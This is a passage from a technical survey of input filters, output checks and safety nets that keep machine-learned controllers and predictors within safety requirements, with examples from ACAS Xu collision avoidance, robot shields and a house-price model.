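No estimate can reveal violations that the samples miss altogether. Kumar's earthquake model breaks the distance rule in a narrow band that fills at most about 0.013% of the domain. A sample of 20,000 random inputs would contain two or three points from this band on average, and sometimes none, so a tree could hardly learn the band's shape.

### Sampling the safe set instead

If the method searches for safe inputs instead of violating ones, and the filter admits only the boxes it finds, then purity limits leaks and poor coverage only causes needless blocks. Suppose RF-ProVe reaches 90% coverage and 99.5% purity in the worked example. A block-list would leak 2 of the 20 violating units. An allow-list would leak about 0.36 units but needlessly block 8 of the 80 harmless ones.

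An allow-list seems the better choice when leaks matter more, though its guarantee can still be weak if violations are rare. For one aircraft network, ε-ProVe's safe boxes cover 97.47% of the domain, and random sampling estimates that about 0.75% of the domain is violating. If 0.5% of every safe box were violating, which the guarantee allows, about two thirds of the violating set would get through. The exact check of the 252 boxes suggests that real leaks are far smaller, but that check was on a different network with only two inputs.

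### Comparison with proven regions

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe, with the exact method and with PREMAP's proven inner approximations. The table also includes the outer approximations that Zhang and colleagues computed for the same tasks on different hardware. VCAS is the set of nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and Dubinsrejoin is the aircraft-steering network. The last two columns give the share of the region that is harmless and the running time.

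| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Harmless | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP, inner | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP, outer | 1 | 100% | 4% | 1.0 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP, inner | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
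| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP, outer | 43 | 100% | 20% | 42 s |

On Dubinsrejoin, RF-ProVe achieves higher coverage than PREMAP's inner approximation with about a seventh of the regions and in a tenth of the time. PREMAP probably stopped at its lower coverage because it reached a limit on the number of rounds, which Zhang and colleagues set at 1,000 in their own tests. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before it reached the 90% target.

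For a block-list that must block every unsafe input, the relevant alternative to RF-ProVe is the outer approximation. On Dubinsrejoin, the outer approximation has a third as many regions as RF-ProVe and a similar running time, but about 20% of what it blocks is harmless. RF-ProVe's main advantages are its high purity and its simple boxes.

The tasks locate the inputs for which a controller picks a certain action, whether or not that action is safe. On VCAS, the action is "Clear of Conflict", which means that the pilot doesn't need to climb or descend. Zhang and colleagues describe a scenario in which this advice is correct. On Dubinsrejoin, the action is the first of four rudder settings together with the first of four throttle settings. A filter would need a requirement that defines when such an action is dangerous, and the set of inputs that violate it could be much smaller or more scattered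 than the sets in these tests.

### Using samples to propose and a verifier to prove

A program can use samples to choose where to divide the input space into boxes, and use a verifier to remove the uncertainty about each box. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for neural networks in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They draw samples, keep mainly those close to the border between safe and unsafe outputs, and train a decision tree on them. Each leaf of the tree is a box, which a verifier tries to prove entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If it can't prove either, the program later divides the box with a new tree.

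The program always works on the unresolved box that an input is most likely to fall in. It calculates this probability from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for each variable. On nine aircraft networks with five inputs each, the unresolved boxes held between 1.5% and 7.6% of the total probability after 47 to 386 seconds. Plain halving didn't finish on any of these networks within two hours.

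As with repeated halving, a filter that also blocks the unresolved boxes lets no unsafe inputs through within the searched region, but it may block many harmless ones. For one of the networks, Li and colleagues proved that about 0.8% of inputs are unsafe and left another 6.8% unresolved. The method also performed poorly on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, leaving 8% to 65% unresolved.

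Sampled regions can also supply training examples. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark the states from which a robot can stay safe. They use RF-ProVe's approach to find regions where the network is wrong, then draw training examples from those regions and check each one. A harmless input in such a region wastes only a little time, but a missed region leaves errors uncorrected. A formal verifier provides the final guarantee.

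For a robot arm with six state variables, this training produced a verified network after about 2,100 rounds, while training on uniformly random examples hadn't succeeded after 5,000. The gain was less clear for balancing a pole on a cart, where the verified safe region was slightly smaller than with an older training method. Clement and colleagues attribute this to curved borders, which boxes fit poorly. Leaving the final proof to a verifier seems sensible. One of the developers of RF-ProVe is also an author of this work.

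### Uneven traffic

RF-ProVe and ε-ProVe sample uniformly, so their percentages are shares of volume. Reliability engineers usually want each input weighted by how often it occurs in use, a distribution they call the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) defines the failure rate this way.

Suppose a filter for the worked example covers 18 of the 20 violating units and misses (7,8]×(6,8]. Its coverage by volume is 90%, regardless of how inputs are distributed. If inputs are spread evenly, 2% of them leak, but if half of all real inputs fall in the missed part, 50% of all inputs leak.

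The sample-size formula works for any distribution, as long as the samples come from the inputs the model will receive in use. Developers can therefore test a finished filter on recorded inputs. If 1,379 independent recorded inputs pass the filter and none makes the model violate the requirement, developers can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of the traffic that passes causes violations. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 6.9 million such inputs with no violations. Both results hold only while future traffic resembles the recordings.

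### Attackers

An attacker chooses inputs, so the share of random inputs that leak is a poor measure of the risk. If leaks fill 0.01% of the domain, random guessing finds one after about 10,000 attempts on average, which takes ten seconds at a thousand attempts per second. An attacker with a copy of the model and the filter may need only one successful call to a verifier to find a leak outside every blocked box. The attacker can then reuse that input repeatedly.

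When a model has many input dimensions, even a small leak can be close to most ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) shows this for data on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Among all error sets of a given size, the one farthest from other points on average is a cap, the part of the surface on one side of a flat cut. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts only about a tenth of the radius from the equator, and nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. The average distance from a point on the sphere to an error set of this size is therefore at most about a tenth of the radius, whatever the set's shape.

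This result shows that an attacker may need to change an input only slightly even when the leaks fill a small volume. But it is about spheres, and it has little bearing on controllers with eight inputs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which restates the result, geometry alone probably doesn't explain the attacks that work on real models.

Research on image classifiers makes the same distinction between the worst case and the average. *PRBench* (2025) compares training methods on both, and calls the share of small random changes that a model withstands arguably more relevant to practical use than whether a single harmful change exists. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, give extreme examples less weight in training so that the model withstands a larger share of random changes.

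Relying on statistical coverage is reasonable when disturbances come from sensor noise or weather. When people may try to get around the filter, coverage of 90% or even 99.9% offers little protection, because an attacker will look for the inputs the filter misses. Such a filter should rely on proven regions instead.

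## Running the filter in a system

Once developers have extracted and narrowed the ranges, a filter needs only the limits of the domain X and of each box. Suppose a system uses the worked example's model with the two exact boxes, (2,4]×(2,8] and (4,8]×(6,8]. It handles each input as follows:

1. Convert the values to the number format that the model uses, and send the input to the fallback if any value is missing.
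2. Compare each value with the limits of X. If one lies outside, send the input to the fallback.
3. Compare the input with the boxes one at a time. If it lies inside one, send it to the fallback.
4. Otherwise, run the model.

The input (5, 7) passes the domain check. It is outside the first box because a is above 4. It meets all four limits of the second box, so the fallback handles it. The input (5, 3) is in neither box, so the model runs and outputs 2.

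With s variables, checking an input against a box takes at most 2s comparisons, and the program can move on as soon as one fails. For requirement 1 of the house-price study, the filter has five boxes with 14 limits each, so it makes at most 84 comparisons, including the domain check. Evaluating the model's 100 trees of depth 3 takes up to 300 comparisons.

The filter needs step 2 because inputs outside X also lie outside every box. These inputs may need a different fallback, since a value outside X often indicates a broken sensor or a typing error.

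### Checking the output instead

For every requirement in the house-price study, the system can use a much simpler safeguard: run the model, check the output, and call the fallback if the requirement fails. For requirement 1, the system only has to check whether the living space is at least 7,000 and the predicted price is below 500,000. This stops every violating input and no harmless ones, so it has full coverage and full purity. The extracted ranges for the same requirement block about 18% of the domain, including an unknown share of harmless inputs.

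The output check also works for models far too large for a verifier, and for inputs outside X. It uses the number the deployed model actually produced, so neither rounding nor retraining can invalidate it. It can repair an answer, for example by raising a price of 499,999 to 500,000. An input filter has to reject an input before anyone knows whether the model's answer would have been acceptable.

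An alternative to an input filter is a "policing function", which checks a model's output at runtime and changes it if it breaks a requirement. The term comes from 2017 work on autonomous systems by Bogdiukiewicz and colleagues. Sato and colleagues argue that an input filter is more efficient because it acts before the model runs, which makes it more useful in systems that must handle failures quickly.

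This reply is weak for ordinary inputs. Every input that the filter lets through still has to go through the model, so the filter adds up to 84 comparisons where the output check adds two. The filter can save time only on the inputs it blocks. The longest possible response times are

- with a filter: filter + the slower of model and fallback
- with an output check: model + check + fallback

Suppose the model takes 1.2 milliseconds, the fallback takes 1 millisecond, and the system must answer within 2 milliseconds. With an output check, a violating input takes at least 2.2 milliseconds and misses the deadline. With a filter, no input takes much more than 1.2 milliseconds. Sato and colleagues' argument therefore holds when the deadline is tight and the model and fallback are both slow. Even then, a system with spare processing power could run the model and fallback at the same time and discard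 one answer.

If a single input and its output are enough to show whether the model met the requirement, an output check should probably be the default. It is also worth adding behind a filter, where it should never find a violation. If it does, the filter is letting through inputs it should block, perhaps because someone installed a new model and forgot to update the filter's ranges.

### Requirements that a single output can't settle

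Fairness and robustness requirements involve comparing the model's answers to several inputs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that decides on loans from income, race and age, with five possible values for race. If the requirement is only that changing the applicant's race must not change the decision, an output check still works. The system runs the model once for each of the five values and compares the answers.

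This stops working if the requirement also allows small differences in income, because there are then too many similar applicants to try. The system could call a solver for every application, which may be acceptable when a decision can wait. Otherwise, it needs violating regions computed in advance, for example by BoxQTE.

Other requirements concern the future. Whether a steering command is safe can depend on where the car will be many steps later, which the command alone doesn't show. Clement and colleagues handle this with a certified region, a set of states from which a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. At each step, their safety filter, or shield, predicts the state that the main controller's command would lead to. If that state is in the region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. This output check works only because a verifier has already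 checked the region.

### Neural networks and lookup tables in ACAS Xu

An output check is also impractical when the correct answers take up too much memory. This is the case for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. The advice comes from lookup tables that need about 4 gigabytes. Current flight management computers have up to 512 megabytes (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026).

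Small neural networks can approximate the ACAS Xu lookup tables, but they sometimes give different advice. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues therefore combined the two in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the input space into boxes along the tables' grid and used verifiers to check each box. A box passes if any advice the network can give in it is also advice the tables give there. For the boxes that fail, the system keeps the original table entries, which form the "safety net". In flight, a check module looks for the current state among these boxes. If the state is in one of them, the system uses the table entry. Otherwise, it runs the network.

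This is an input filter with an unusually good fallback, because the table's answer is correct by definition. An output check would compare the network's advice with the tables, so the aircraft would have to carry all 4 gigabytes of them. The filter needs only the parts of the tables where the network may be wrong, which are far smaller. Damour and colleagues report that the failed boxes take up about 4 kilobytes for each of two selected networks, while Christensen and colleagues cite 162 and 39 kilobytes from the same study.

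The proof covers only part of the system, however. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and assumed that they were already at the same altitude, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate verifier checked them in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers then needed two to three days for the boxes it couldn't decide. With all five inputs, there would be about 37 billion boxes, which would take several hundred years at the same rate on the same hardware. Damour and colleagues argue that the fixed speeds are the worst case most of the time, but this is weaker than a proof for every speed.

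### Rounding inputs to a grid

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, use exhaustive testing instead of a verifier. Their system first rounds each state to the nearest point on a fixed grid, so the networks receive only grid points. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong.

The same idea works for the worked example. If the system rounds a and b to whole numbers, there are only 121 possible inputs. Running the model on all of them finds 20 that break the requirement, and a filter with these 20 points is exact. The test is a proof because it covers every input the model can receive after rounding. Kumar's grid search missed the narrow band of violations in the earthquake model, but it would have been a valid proof for a system that rounded its inputs to that grid.

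Christensen and colleagues built their prototype for two simplified, open-source versions of the collision-avoidance system, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
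| Time per decision on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

Both versions fit into the available memory and run in far less than the one second allowed. In the vertical version, errors on just over 2% of the points take up more than 99% of the memory. Much of that comes from how the program stores them, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

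The main drawback is that the guarantee holds only for the rounded states. The original system interpolates between grid points, so its advice there can differ from the prototype's. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover everything between the grid points, giving a stronger guarantee that takes much longer to prove. The grid also becomes unmanageable with more inputs. Seven inputs with 100 values each would give 10¹⁴ points. Christensen and colleagues warn that a system built to the full standards would be considerably larger than their prototype.

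### Stating operating limits to a certifier

People can also use the list of regions to see in advance when the system won't use the model, whereas an output check catches a problem only after the model has produced a bad answer. Aviation regulators care about this difference because they expect developers to declare the conditions under which a system may operate, usually called the operational design domain. Torens and Gupta (2025) give examples including a range of altitudes, certain weather, or daytime between 10 am and 2 pm. They list monitoring these conditions during operation as mandatory under certification guidance, along with checking that the conditions match the training data.

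The domain check in step 2 is a simple form of this supervision, and the boxes add exceptions within the domain. The check covers only the model's own inputs, so it can't detect fog unless one of them measures visibility. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats the domain of the whole system separately from that of its machine-learned part and describes processes for specifying both.

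European rules on this are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In a September 2026 summary for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) includes operational monitoring and human oversight among its practical considerations. EASA has also requested comments on a new version of its technical guidance that extends the guidance to more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning.

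Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets several of EASA's existing objectives, because the developers have compared the network with the correct answer at every grid point. For example, EASA asks for a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, but the rounded system has no new inputs. This is the developers' own reading of the guidance, and they don't report that EASA has accepted it. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* proposes reusable patterns for arguing that a system meets the coming industry standard, and applies them to ACAS Xu.

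### Choosing a fallback

Developers who know the regions in advance also know which inputs the fallback must handle, which makes it easier to design. In the worked example, a fallback that always outputs 2 meets the requirement y < 3. For more accuracy, they can train a small decision tree for the two boxes alone and run the verifier on it there, which takes much less time than verifying a large model on the whole domain.

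But meeting the requirement doesn't make the fallback good. It also receives the harmless inputs in the boxes, which the model would have handled correctly. Let q be the share of blocked inputs that are violating in real traffic. Suppose the model does no harm on the others. The filter then reduces harm only if

q × (harm from a violating output) > average harm per input from the fallback

If only 5% of the blocked inputs are violating, a violation has to be more than 20 times as harmful as an average fallback answer for the filter to reduce harm. A filter with low purity can therefore make a system worse even if it blocks every violating input.

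A fallback that performs poorly on its own can still be useful in combination with the main controller. Clement and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated model race car that had to avoid obstacles with delayed steering and disturbed sensor readings. Used alone, the main controller crashed in all five runs and the backup controller crashed in four. With the shield switching between them, the car didn't crash in any run. The shield intervened 58% of the time on average. As a second fallback, the car braked whenever its predicted state left the certified region or it exceeded its operating limits.

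Five runs are too few to establish a low crash rate. If the true rate were 45%, five runs would still have a 5% chance of producing no crashes. Clement and colleagues also drove a physical car around an unfamiliar track with six obstacles, again without a collision. Their proof assumes the car moves exactly as the verified model of the backup controller predicts, which no real car does.

### Overload and deliberate blocking

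Fallbacks that involve people have limited capacity. Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications a day, its filter blocks 0.5% of them, and its staff can review 100 a day. The staff can review all 50 blocked applications. But if an attacker learns the limits of one box and submits another 200 applications inside it every day, the backlog grows by 150 a day. The filter still keeps all of these applications from reaching the model, but honest applicants whose applications fall in the boxes wait longer and longer for a review.

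An attacker may also prefer the fallback because it is easier to fool. If the system approves blocked applications by default, an attacker can get approved by submitting an application that falls inside a box. Refusing them by default is safer in this respect, but it lets an attacker who can alter other people's data get those people refused. Developers should therefore test the fallback against deliberate misuse and monitor how much traffic each box blocks. A sudden rise could mean an attack, a faulty sensor or a change in ordinary inputs.

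### Sensor error and safety margins

Sensor error can cause leaks only if the filter and the model receive different readings. If they receive the same readings, the filter blocks every one that would make the model break the requirement, even if the reading is wrong. The simplest precaution is therefore to take one reading, store it and use it for both.

Some systems can't do this, for example because the filter runs on a separate device with its own sensor. Suppose the two readings can differ by up to 0.2 in each variable. The filter might read (4.15, 5), which is outside both boxes of the worked example, while the model reads (4, 5) and outputs 3. To prevent this, developers have to widen each box by 0.2 on every side:

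- the column becomes [1.8,4.2]×[1.8,8.2], with an area of 2.4 × 6.4 = 15.36
- the arm becomes [3.8,8.2]×[5.8,8.2], with an area of 4.4 × 2.4 = 10.56
- the two now overlap in [3.8,4.2]×[5.8,8.2], with an area of 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96

The filter blocks 15.36 + 10.56 − 0.96 = 24.96 units instead of 20, so its purity falls from 100% to 80%. This loss grows with the number of input dimensions. A margin of 2% of a box's width on each side increases the area of a two-dimensional box by 8%, but the volume of a seven-dimensional box by 32%. The limits of the domain also need a margin, but it must extend inwards.

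A different problem arises if the requirement applies to the true value rather than the sensor's reading. Kumar's groundwater rule applies where the water is deeper than 5 metres. If the gauge can be wrong by 0.1 metres, water at 5.05 metres may give a reading of 4.95, which the rule doesn't cover. Widening the boxes afterwards may not be enough, because the search never looked for violations at such readings. Developers should change the rule to start at 4.9 metres before they extract the ranges.

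Readings that hover around the edge of a box can also make the system switch back and forth between model and fallback, which could be dangerous in a vehicle. Control engineers often address this by using two limits. In the example, the fallback could take over once a falls to 4 and hand back control only after a has risen above 4.2.

### Updating the filter

The filter needs a new check after each retraining, so slow extraction can limit how often developers update the model. A run of almost a day, like some in the house-price study, is too long for a model that is retrained every night. Developers should also install the model and its filter as one package, so that the system won't start if their versions don't match. Otherwise, a new model may run behind an old filter with no visible sign of trouble.

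### Retraining on the extracted regions

Developers can also use the regions to improve the model, so that the filter has less to block. Clement and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for this. They train the network that marks the certified region on examples from extracted regions, and compare the results with those of an older method. The older method searches for individual errors by following the network's gradients, the directions in which small changes to an input bring it closer to an error. In the table, the certified share is the percentage of safe states that the verified network recognises as safe.

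| Task | State variables | Certified share: single errors | Certified share: regions | Total time: single errors | Total time: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model race car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

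Training on regions took less time on all five tasks and was the only method that produced a verified network for the race car. The certified share rose substantially for the robot arm but hardly changed on the other three tasks that both methods completed. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the older method's times varied widely. For the robot arm, their standard deviation was larger than their mean.

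The result may not hold for a model such as the house-price ensemble. Clement and colleagues can calculate from the safety conditions how the network should change at each violating state. When a house violates the requirement, we know only that the predicted price is too low, so someone still has to supply the correct price.

### Grading violations by severity

A filter treats all violations alike, but some do much more harm than others. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) proposes replacing the verdict "safe" or "unsafe" with several levels. For example, if a network mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, the car can still slow down, because a yield sign also calls for caution. Mistaking the stop sign for a speed limit sign is much worse.

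They tested the idea on a simulated robot that follows a person. In one test, the person walks towards the robot, which should back away quickly in a straight line. With bright patches in the camera image or slight noise, the robot's movements stayed within looser speed limits that the analysts considered tolerable. A simulated sensor failure made the robot exceed even those looser limits. An ordinary verifier would have reported all three disturbances as equally unsafe.

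In a second test, the verifier checked 50 cases from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with slight changes to every pixel. When only the exact class counted as correct, it proved 27 cases safe, found violations in 11 and ran out of time on 12. When the network only had to avoid confusing animals with vehicles, it proved 45 safe, found a violation in one and ran out of time on four.

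The levels depend on the analyst's judgement. In the intermediate level of the photograph test, horses belong to both the mammals and the land vehicles, so mistaking a horse for a car counts as tolerable. That may make sense for a driver who has to avoid both, but probably not for someone counting animals.

Severity levels could also give a filter more than one response. In the worked example, the output is 4 in the cell (2,4]×(6,8] and 3 in the other two violating cells. Developers could extract ranges for y < 4 as well as for y < 3. Every input that violates y < 4 also violates y < 3, so the extra search only has to cover the boxes already found for y < 3. The system could then stop completely for the 4 units where the output is 4, and use simpler software for the other 16.
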